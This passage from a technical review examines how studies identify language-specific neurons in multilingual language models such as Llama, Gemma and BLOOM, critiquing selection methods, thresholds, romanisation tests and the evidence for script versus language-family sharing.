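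The researchers tested what the neurons do during generation. They divided Llama's English neurons by the sign of their average on English and tried to steer the model's output from one language to another, using one part at a time. They also set the other language's neurons to suit the direction of the switch. The table gives the share of outputs in the intended language, averaged over six languages:

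| English neurons used | From English to another language | From another language to English |
|---|---|---|
| LAPE's 61 | 1% | 97% |
| 68 with a positive average | 15% | 96% |
| Those with a negative average | 75% | 71% |
| The top 68 with a negative average | 76% | 43% |

Neurons that are usually on for English help the model produce English, while neurons that are usually off for English help it switch to another language. The top 68 neurons with a negative average steer the model away from English just as effectively as the whole set does, so the number of neurons doesn't explain the difference. This fits the description of the neurons with a negative average as "not English" neurons. It also means that LAPE's list works well for switching a model into English but is nearly useless for switching it out of English.

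Kojima and colleagues found some evidence of this in 2024. Half of the neurons they selected for each language had reliably low, usually negative, values in that language. In the smallest XGLM model, fixing only the high-value neurons for English raised the share of English text from 40% to 62%, while fixing only the low-value neurons raised it to 77%. English was the only one of the six languages for which the low-value neurons worked better. Their method also uses the full range of values, so it would have been natural to compare it with the overlap method, but the 2026 comparison does not include it.

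Negative values can't fully explain the shortage of English neurons. The overlap method finds only 264 in Llama, even counting single-language and multi-language neurons together. That is the fewest of the seven languages, compared with 347 for Vietnamese, 403 for Chinese and 999 for Indonesian. Either of the older explanations could account for the rest of the shortage.

Separate evidence from English grammar shows that models use values below zero. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) selected the 1% of neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B whose gate inputs were distributed least like a bell curve. When only the negative gate inputs of these neurons were set to zero, the models became much worse at telling grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones.

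As a control, Kong and colleagues did the same to the least unusual neurons, adding more until perplexity had risen by the same amount. In Llama this took 35% to 40% of all neurons, and grammar stayed largely intact. But error rates on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge rose by about 11 points in the control, compared with 4 points after changing the unusual neurons. The result shows that an above-zero test ignores part of a neuron's range that the model uses. It doesn't show that negative values carry information about language, because the study did not compare languages.

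### Selecting neurons at the gated product

The product of the gate activation and the second factor is above zero about half the time in every language. Measuring activation rates on this product therefore gives each language a share of about one seventh. Every neuron then has nearly the maximum entropy, so ranking neurons by entropy mostly sorts them by noise.

The researchers ran all three methods on the product to see how much selectivity each would lose. These are the results for Llama on Wikipedia:

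| Neurons selected from | Patched at | LAPE | Three-way, specific | Overlap, single-language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Gate | 22.8 | 126.0 | 273.7 |
| Product | Gate | 4.5 | 13.3 | 193.9 |
| Product | Product | 3.9 | 9.9 | 97.2 |

When only the selection switches to the product, the overlap method loses 29% of its selectivity, LAPE loses 80% and the three-way scheme loses 89%. The overlap method keeps most of its selectivity because two distributions can both be centred on zero but have different shapes. For instance, a neuron might take large positive and negative values on Japanese but stay close to zero on French.

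The last row is lower for every method because mean-patching changes less at the product than at the gate. Positive and negative values largely cancel when averaged at the product, so a neuron's averages for different languages are about four times closer together than at the gate.

The above-zero test fails when applied to the product, but other activity measures can work there. Armstrong and colleagues selected neurons by the average size of the product, ignoring its sign, and did large and well-targeted damage. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also used the product to find the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose between singular and plural verbs. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly when they held all the others at their averages. Researchers can therefore use the product, which is the quantity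 that later layers receive, and still study individual neurons, as long as they record more than its sign.

### One threshold for every layer

LAPE and the three-way scheme apply the same activity threshold τ to every layer, but gates are above zero much more often in some layers than in others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average activation rate is 0.38 in the first layer, falls to 0.16 in the 18th and rises to 0.48 in the last. Kargaran and colleagues got a τ of 0.554 for this model on programming languages. At that threshold, a neuron in the last layer counts as strongly active if its rate is 16% above the layer's average, while a neuron in the 18th layer needs a rate more than three times its layer's average.

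A single τ should therefore favour the last layer. It should also push language counts up there, since a neuron with a high rate in every language can pass for many of them at once. This is an inference from layer averages, not a tested result, but the counts for individual layers allow a rough check:

| Layer | Average rate | Language-specific | Language-related | Single-language | Multi-language |
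|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 6 | 15 | 22 | 2 |
| 18 | 0.16 | 28 | 92 | 36 | 22 |
| 29 | 0.31 | 314 | 297 | 504 | 43 |
| 32 | 0.48 | 72 | 504 | 223 | 166 |
| All 32 | 0.25 | 1,814 | 2,716 | 2,972 | 654 |

In the last layer, the three-way scheme finds seven language-related neurons for every language-specific one, compared with 1.5 in the whole model. A threshold that is too easy to pass would produce such a high ratio. But the overlap method, which uses no activity threshold, also finds an unusually large share of its multi-language neurons in the last layer (25%, compared with 19% of the three-way scheme's language-related neurons). So the last layer probably does contain many shared neurons, and τ may make language-specific neurons look rarer there than they are. Language-related neurons also outnumber language-specific ones by more than three to one in the 18th layer, where gates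 open least often, so the activation rate is not the only influence on the ratio.

The same reasoning applies to the four stages that Zhang and colleagues described, if gates in their Mistral-based model vary with depth in a similar way. A single τ makes it harder for middle-layer neurons to count as general, so the threshold probably does not explain why general neurons dominate there. It could explain why general neurons reach their maximum in the last layer, because a single τ would tend to produce a maximum there.

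A separate percentile threshold for each layer would remove this bias but introduce another, because every layer would then have the same proportion of rates above its threshold, even if language matters more in some layers. Reporting the counts under both rules would show which parts of a layer profile depend on the choice of threshold.

By every method, most of Llama's language neurons are in its later layers. The last eight of the 32 layers contain 67% of the neurons LAPE selects, 78% of the language-specific ones and 80% of the single-language ones. The first four layers contain only 3% to 4% of the neurons that LAPE and the overlap method select, compared with 12.5% if they were spread evenly, although the paper describes the distribution as U-shaped, with a second concentration in the early layers. *Language Arithmetics* also finds a concentration in the later layers of the same model,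 with the neurons for Germanic languages mostly around layers 24 to 26.

### No class for language-agnostic neurons

The overlap method has no language-agnostic category. It leaves 455,126 of Llama's neurons unselected, which means only that no group of languages has activation distributions far enough from those of the others. A neuron whose best split scores 0.41 is unselected, and so is a neuron whose distributions are identical in all seven languages.

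The overlaps could still give a stricter definition of "language-agnostic" than the language count does, for example by requiring every pair of languages to overlap by at least 0.9. Neuron F, which is agnostic by the count, would fail because French overlaps with the other languages by only 0.35. Neuron C from the earlier tables would also fail. It is active on 90% of English tokens and 60% of Japanese tokens, a difference of 0.30, so the two distributions can overlap by at most 0.70.

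That definition would also have problems. A neuron whose activation is nearly always slightly below zero would easily meet it, although the neuron may do very little in any language. Identical distributions, like equal activation rates, also do not show that a neuron responds to the same content in every language.

As in the three-way scheme, the labels depend on which languages the researcher tests. Here, adding a language can remove a neuron's label, because a language with intermediate values can overlap with both groups. Suppose Spanish and French overlap by 0.30 on a neuron, and Portuguese overlaps with each of them by 0.60. Every way of splitting the three languages into two groups leaves an overlap of 0.60 between the groups, which is above the 0.40 limit. The neuron therefore loses its label, though its values on Spanish and French have not changed.

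## What neurons shared by some languages respond to

LAPE, the three-way count and the overlap method all find neurons that Chinese and Japanese share, but none shows what those neurons respond to. The four main candidates are the writing system, the language family, the content of the texts, and how much text in each language the model saw in training. They are hard to tell apart because they usually occur together. French and Spanish, for example, are related, use the same alphabet and are both common online.

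*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, from April 2026, separates script from the rest by rewriting the same sentences in different letters.

### The same sentences in Latin letters

The researchers took about 1,000 sentences in each of eleven languages, including Hindi, Urdu, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and automatically converted those in non-Latin scripts into Latin letters. They applied LAPE separately to the original and romanised texts in two Llama models, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B, and in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. If a neuron responds to Hindi itself rather than to the letters it is written in, LAPE should select it both times.

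To compare the two sets of neurons, the researchers used the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = (neurons in both sets) / (neurons in at least one set)

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no neurons in common. Two sets of 100 neurons that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33, although they have half their neurons in common.

Between the original and romanised versions of a language, the index averaged about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. If the two sets are equally large, they share about a fifth of their neurons in the smaller model and two fifths in the larger one. The researchers call the sets "near-disjoint", which is fair for the smaller model but not for the larger one. Even removing only the accents from romanised text changed many of the neurons in the set.

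The overlap may be low because the models don't understand romanised text. The researchers tested this by having them translate it into English and scoring the results for similarity to a reference translation. Llama-3-8B scored 0.67 on romanised Russian, compared with 0.75 on Russian in its original script. The gap was larger for Hindi (0.42 romanised, 0.72 original) and Japanese (0.14 romanised, 0.67 original). Unfamiliarity with romanised text is therefore a good explanation for the low overlap in Japanese but a poor one in Russian. Llama-3.2-1B understood romanised text much less well than the 8B model and also had less overlap, so the two may be connected.

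Romanising every language at once also changes what LAPE compares. Suppose a neuron responds to Latin letters. In the original texts it is active only for English and Spanish, so it has low entropy and LAPE may select it. In the romanised texts it is active for all eleven languages, so LAPE drops it. English and Spanish can therefore end up with fewer selected neurons even though their own text has hardly changed. Romanising only one language at a time would avoid this.

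The researchers also found almost no overlap between romanised languages and English, and concluded that romanised text has a separate representation. The low overlap was nearly inevitable, because LAPE finds so few English neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Language Arithmetics* counted 61 for English and 781 for Hindi. Even if all 61 were also Hindi neurons, the index would be only 61/781, or 0.08.

Hindi and Urdu offer a more natural test. Their everyday spoken forms are very similar, but Hindi is written in Devanagari and Urdu in a form of the Arabic script. The study includes both, so one could compare their overlap in neurons with that of Hindi and Marathi, which are less similar but share a script.

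### Shuffled words and sparse features

In a second test, the researchers kept the script and shuffled the words within each sentence. The Jaccard index between the original and shuffled versions was about 0.60, so roughly three quarters of the neurons stayed the same. The index often exceeded 0.70 for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the languages written in Cyrillic. The researchers conclude that these neurons respond more to words and letters than to sentence structure.

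That is plausible, although an activation rate is an average over tokens, and shuffling leaves most tokens unchanged. Chinese, Japanese and Thai put no spaces between words, so if the procedure split sentences at spaces, it would have left much of their text in order. This would not explain the high values for Korean and Russian.

The researchers repeated both tests on features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity using only a few of its many thousands of features at a time. Researchers use these features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, while a feature is more likely to represent just one.

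Features were at least as sensitive to script as neurons were. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between original and romanised text rose to about 0.3 for neurons near the ninth of 16 layers, but stayed low in all layers for features. Shuffling also changed the features of several Latin-script languages more than their neurons. The researchers attribute this to many neurons carrying the same information about a language, which hides differences that are visible in the features. In Gemma-2-2B, however, the features were also stable under shuffling.

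The selection rules also differ: a feature belongs to every language in which its activation rate is at least 80% of its highest rate, while neurons have to pass one fixed threshold. Under the features' rule, Neuron D from the earlier tables would belong to both Japanese and Chinese, with rates of 0.52 and 0.48. Applying the same rule to features and neurons would show how much of the contrast between them comes from the selection.

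*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* applies a similar rule, with a 50% cut-off, to 15 languages and finds 540 language-specific features among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B. Features shared by two to eight languages are mostly in the middle and late layers, like the language-specific ones, while those shared by nine to fifteen are mostly in the early and middle layers. If neurons follow the same pattern, the language-related category combines two groups that should be separate.

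A language-specific feature can also be specific to a kind of text. An automatically generated description of one English feature mentions numbers, dates and conjunctions in formal writing.

### Do script-independent neurons matter more?

The researchers tested whether the models rely on the neurons that survive each change. They replaced the values of the neurons from the romanisation test with averages from the other language (Hindi for English, and English for Hindi), and set those from the shuffling test to zero. The table gives perplexity after the intervention divided by perplexity before, so a ratio above 1 means the model predicts text less well.

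| Neurons changed | Language | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survive romanisation | English | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Survive romanisation | Hindi | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.23 |
| Original script only | English | 1.50 | 0.82 | 5.21 |
| Original script only | Hindi | 0.31 | 7.74 | 0.68 |
| Survive shuffling | English | 1.12 | 0.93 | 3.05 |
| Survive shuffling | Hindi | 2.79 | 4.35 | 1.11 |
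| Original order only | English | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Original order only | Hindi | 1.08 | 0.86 | 0.40 |

The paper's main conclusion is that generation depends most on neurons that are unaffected by surface changes. This fits the shuffling results, where changing the surviving neurons always does more damage than changing the others. It does not fit the romanisation results in the two Llama models, where changing the surviving neurons has little effect. In an appendix, the paper also concludes that representations not tied to script "are not causally important in generation".

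Changing the script-bound Hindi neurons cuts perplexity to less than a third of its original value in Llama-3.2-1B but multiplies it by almost eight in Llama-3-8B. The researchers attribute the drop to the smaller model switching to English. But a switch to English should raise perplexity on a given Hindi text, so this explanation works only if they measured perplexity on text the model generated.

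These ratios are also weak evidence about what the model needs for ordinary text, because perplexity was so high to begin with. The absolute changes the paper reports imply a perplexity of about 2,350 for English in Llama-3.2-1B before any intervention. Qin and colleagues measured 18 for the instruction-tuned version of that model, though on different text.

Some evidence links the neurons that survive romanisation to language family. The researchers tested how well each neuron's average activation in a language predicts the language's family, grammar and sound system, as recorded in a database. The surviving neurons gave the best predictions, although the differences between groups of neurons were small in Gemma-2-2B. Each score is also the best of many possible predictions from a small number of languages, so some scores could be high by chance.

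### Which languages overlap

*Language Arithmetics* compares 21 languages in their usual scripts. In Llama-3.1-8B, Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons, and Dutch and Afrikaans share 250. The paper's neuron counts for each language give Jaccard indices of 0.52 and 0.44 for these pairs. The Romance languages also share many neurons, while languages in non-Latin scripts share few with those in Latin script.

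The Germanic and Romance languages in the study all use the Latin alphabet, so the neurons they share could reflect language family or script. Comparing Russian and Polish would be more informative, because both are Slavic but only Polish uses the Latin alphabet. If they share as few neurons as the general pattern suggests, script matters more than family for the neurons that LAPE selects.

These indices also depend on how many neurons each language has, which depends on the cut-off. With the 1% of neurons lowest in entropy, Korean has 556 neurons and Maltese 617, so their index can be at most 0.90. With the lowest 5%, Korean has 1,484 and Maltese 5,043, and the maximum falls to 0.29. A looser cut-off also adds neurons that more languages share. Overlaps from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless each study reports how many neurons each language has.

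Training data may also affect the counts. The researchers observe that languages in non-Latin scripts have more neurons, and at the 1% cut-off Tibetan, Hindi and Chinese do. At 5%, however, Maltese, Afrikaans, Danish and Norwegian all have more than Chinese. These four languages use the Latin alphabet and probably made up a small part of the training data.

Besides the strong overlap between Indonesian and Malay, Rahmanisa and colleagues found other groups that shared neurons among their 18 languages. Italian, French and Portuguese shared neurons in the 7-billion-parameter SeaLLMs3. So did Chinese and Japanese, which fits the 25% overlap that Tang and colleagues had reported. Haitian Creole shared neurons with French, the source of most of its vocabulary.

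Vietnamese overlapped moderately with Thai, although the two languages belong to different families and use different scripts. Rahmanisa and colleagues suggest regional or historical ties, but SeaLLMs3 was built for Southeast Asian languages, so extra training in both languages could also explain the overlap. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* gave a similar explanation for the neurons that English and Chinese share in Qwen3-4B.

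The most surprising overlap is among Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili, which are unrelated languages from the Andes, the Caribbean and East Africa. Rahmanisa and colleagues suggest that these languages may rely on more general neurons. All three use the Latin alphabet and have very little training data. SeaLLMs3 translates poorly into all of them, scoring 0.6 for Quechua, 3.1 for Swahili and 5.1 for Haitian Creole on a standard translation measure, compared with 30.0 for Indonesian.

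Perhaps these neurons respond to unfamiliar text in Latin letters, which the model reads as many short word pieces. One could test this by giving the model invented words. If the same neurons became active, they would not be tied to any of the three languages. One could also check whether romanised Hindi activates them. The romanisation study compared romanised text with English, but a rare language in Latin script might be a closer match to romanised text.

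Rahmanisa and colleagues also increased the activations of one language's neurons while Qwen2.5-0.5B translated from English into a different language, which the prompt did not name. Doing this with the Malay neurons improved translations into Indonesian, and doing it with the Indonesian neurons improved translations into Malay. This doesn't prove that the two languages use the same neurons. The model may have written Malay when the correct translation was Indonesian, and Malay would score better than English text because it shares many words with Indonesian.

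### Testing language families

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* selects neurons by the direction in which they move the model's internal vectors. For each language, the researchers calculated the average vector in every layer. They then looked for two kinds of neurons:

- Type-1 neurons, in the first 20 layers, move a sentence's vector towards a midpoint between its own language and English.
- Type-2 neurons, in the last 12 layers, move it towards the average for its own language.

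They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons of each type for Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian. Equal set sizes make the Jaccard indices easier to compare. These are the indices for the type-2 neurons:

| Languages | LLaMA3-8B | Mistral-7B | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch and Italian | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Japanese and Korean | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Korean and Italian | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
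| Korean and Dutch | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Japanese and Italian | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Japanese and Dutch | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The type-1 indices are higher, ranging from 0.39 to 0.75, partly because all four sets of type-1 neurons move vectors towards English. In Mistral and Aya Expanse, Korean shares more of these neurons with Dutch and Italian than with Japanese.

The researchers call the type-2 pattern "language-family specificity", with English, Dutch and Italian as one family and Japanese and Korean as the other. Dutch and Italian are both Indo-European, though from different branches, and they share an alphabet. But most linguists do not consider Japanese and Korean related, and their scripts differ, so their overlap is evidence against script as the only explanation but not evidence for family. Similar grammar could explain it, since both languages put the verb last and mark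 the roles of nouns with particles.

The study also measured how much of the variation in a neuron's activity the two "families" explain. For the type-2 neurons in LLaMA3-8B, the average was between 0.22 and 0.25. A neuron that is active only for Japanese would score 0.38, because being active for one of the two Asian languages already separates the groups. A high score therefore does not show that Japanese and Korean share the neuron.

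Deactivating neurons gives better evidence that some of the sharing is real. The researchers zeroed each language's type-2 neurons and compared the direction of the average Japanese vector in the last layer before and after, using a similarity score where 1 means no change. In LLaMA3-8B, the similarity fell to 0.39 without the Japanese neurons and to 0.52 without the Korean ones, but only to 0.74 without the Italian ones and 0.78 without the Dutch ones. In Aya Expanse, removing the Korean, Italian or Dutch neurons had nearly the same small effect on Japanese.

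When the researchers disabled the type-2 neurons for the prompt's language, the models sometimes switched to another language. Some Japanese prompts produced Chinese text, which fits the two languages' shared characters rather than their language families or grammar.

### How concepts come to share neurons

The neurons discussed so far distinguish between languages or move vectors towards one. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* instead looks for neurons that respond to a particular meaning and follows them through training. The researchers chose 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", and collected English sentences with and without each one. They machine-translated the sentences into other languages, then scored how well each neuron's activity picked out the sentences containing the concept.

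In the 560-million-parameter BLOOM model, the scores for different languages were only weakly correlated after 1,000 training steps and much more strongly correlated after 400,000. The overlap among the 500 best neurons for each concept also grew, reaching one sixth (a Jaccard index of about 0.09). Most of the sharing was in the middle layers. Over the same period, the language of a text became harder to identify from the first layer's vectors. The researchers think that limited capacity leads a model to replace separate representations of a concept with a common one.

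One experiment set the 500 neurons for a concept to their typical values on Spanish sentences about it, then let the model write without a prompt. After 10,000 training steps, setting the "earthquake" neurons this way led to Spanish text about earthquakes. After 400,000 steps, it led to English text on the same subject. Using neurons found with Swahili sentences never led to Swahili text.

The neurons therefore seem to represent the concept without forcing the model to write in the language in which the researchers found them. The model's use of English is less informative, because English is the most common language in BLOOM's training data and may be what the model writes by default.

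Script still made a difference to how similar the concept neurons were. Assamese and Bengali formed a cluster, as did Hindi and Marathi, and there was a clear divide between Latin and non-Latin scripts. But Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu also had similar concept neurons. These four languages belong to the Dravidian family and each has its own script, so shared letters cannot explain the similarity. (Huang and colleagues' result for whole sentences, where German matched French slightly better than Chinese did, leaves script and family mixed together.)

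This apparent disagreement with the romanisation study may come largely from how the two studies select neurons. LAPE selects neurons that are active in few languages and discards those that respond to a meaning in all of them. The concept study selects neurons that respond to a meaning, so it is more likely to find content that languages share. A model could contain both kinds of neuron.

The models also differ in their training data. BLOOM's is spread more evenly across languages than Llama's, and a model trained mostly on English may be less likely to develop neurons shared by Tamil and Telugu. Applying both selection methods to the four Dravidian languages in BLOOM, in their own scripts and in Latin letters, would help separate the effect of the method from that of the model.
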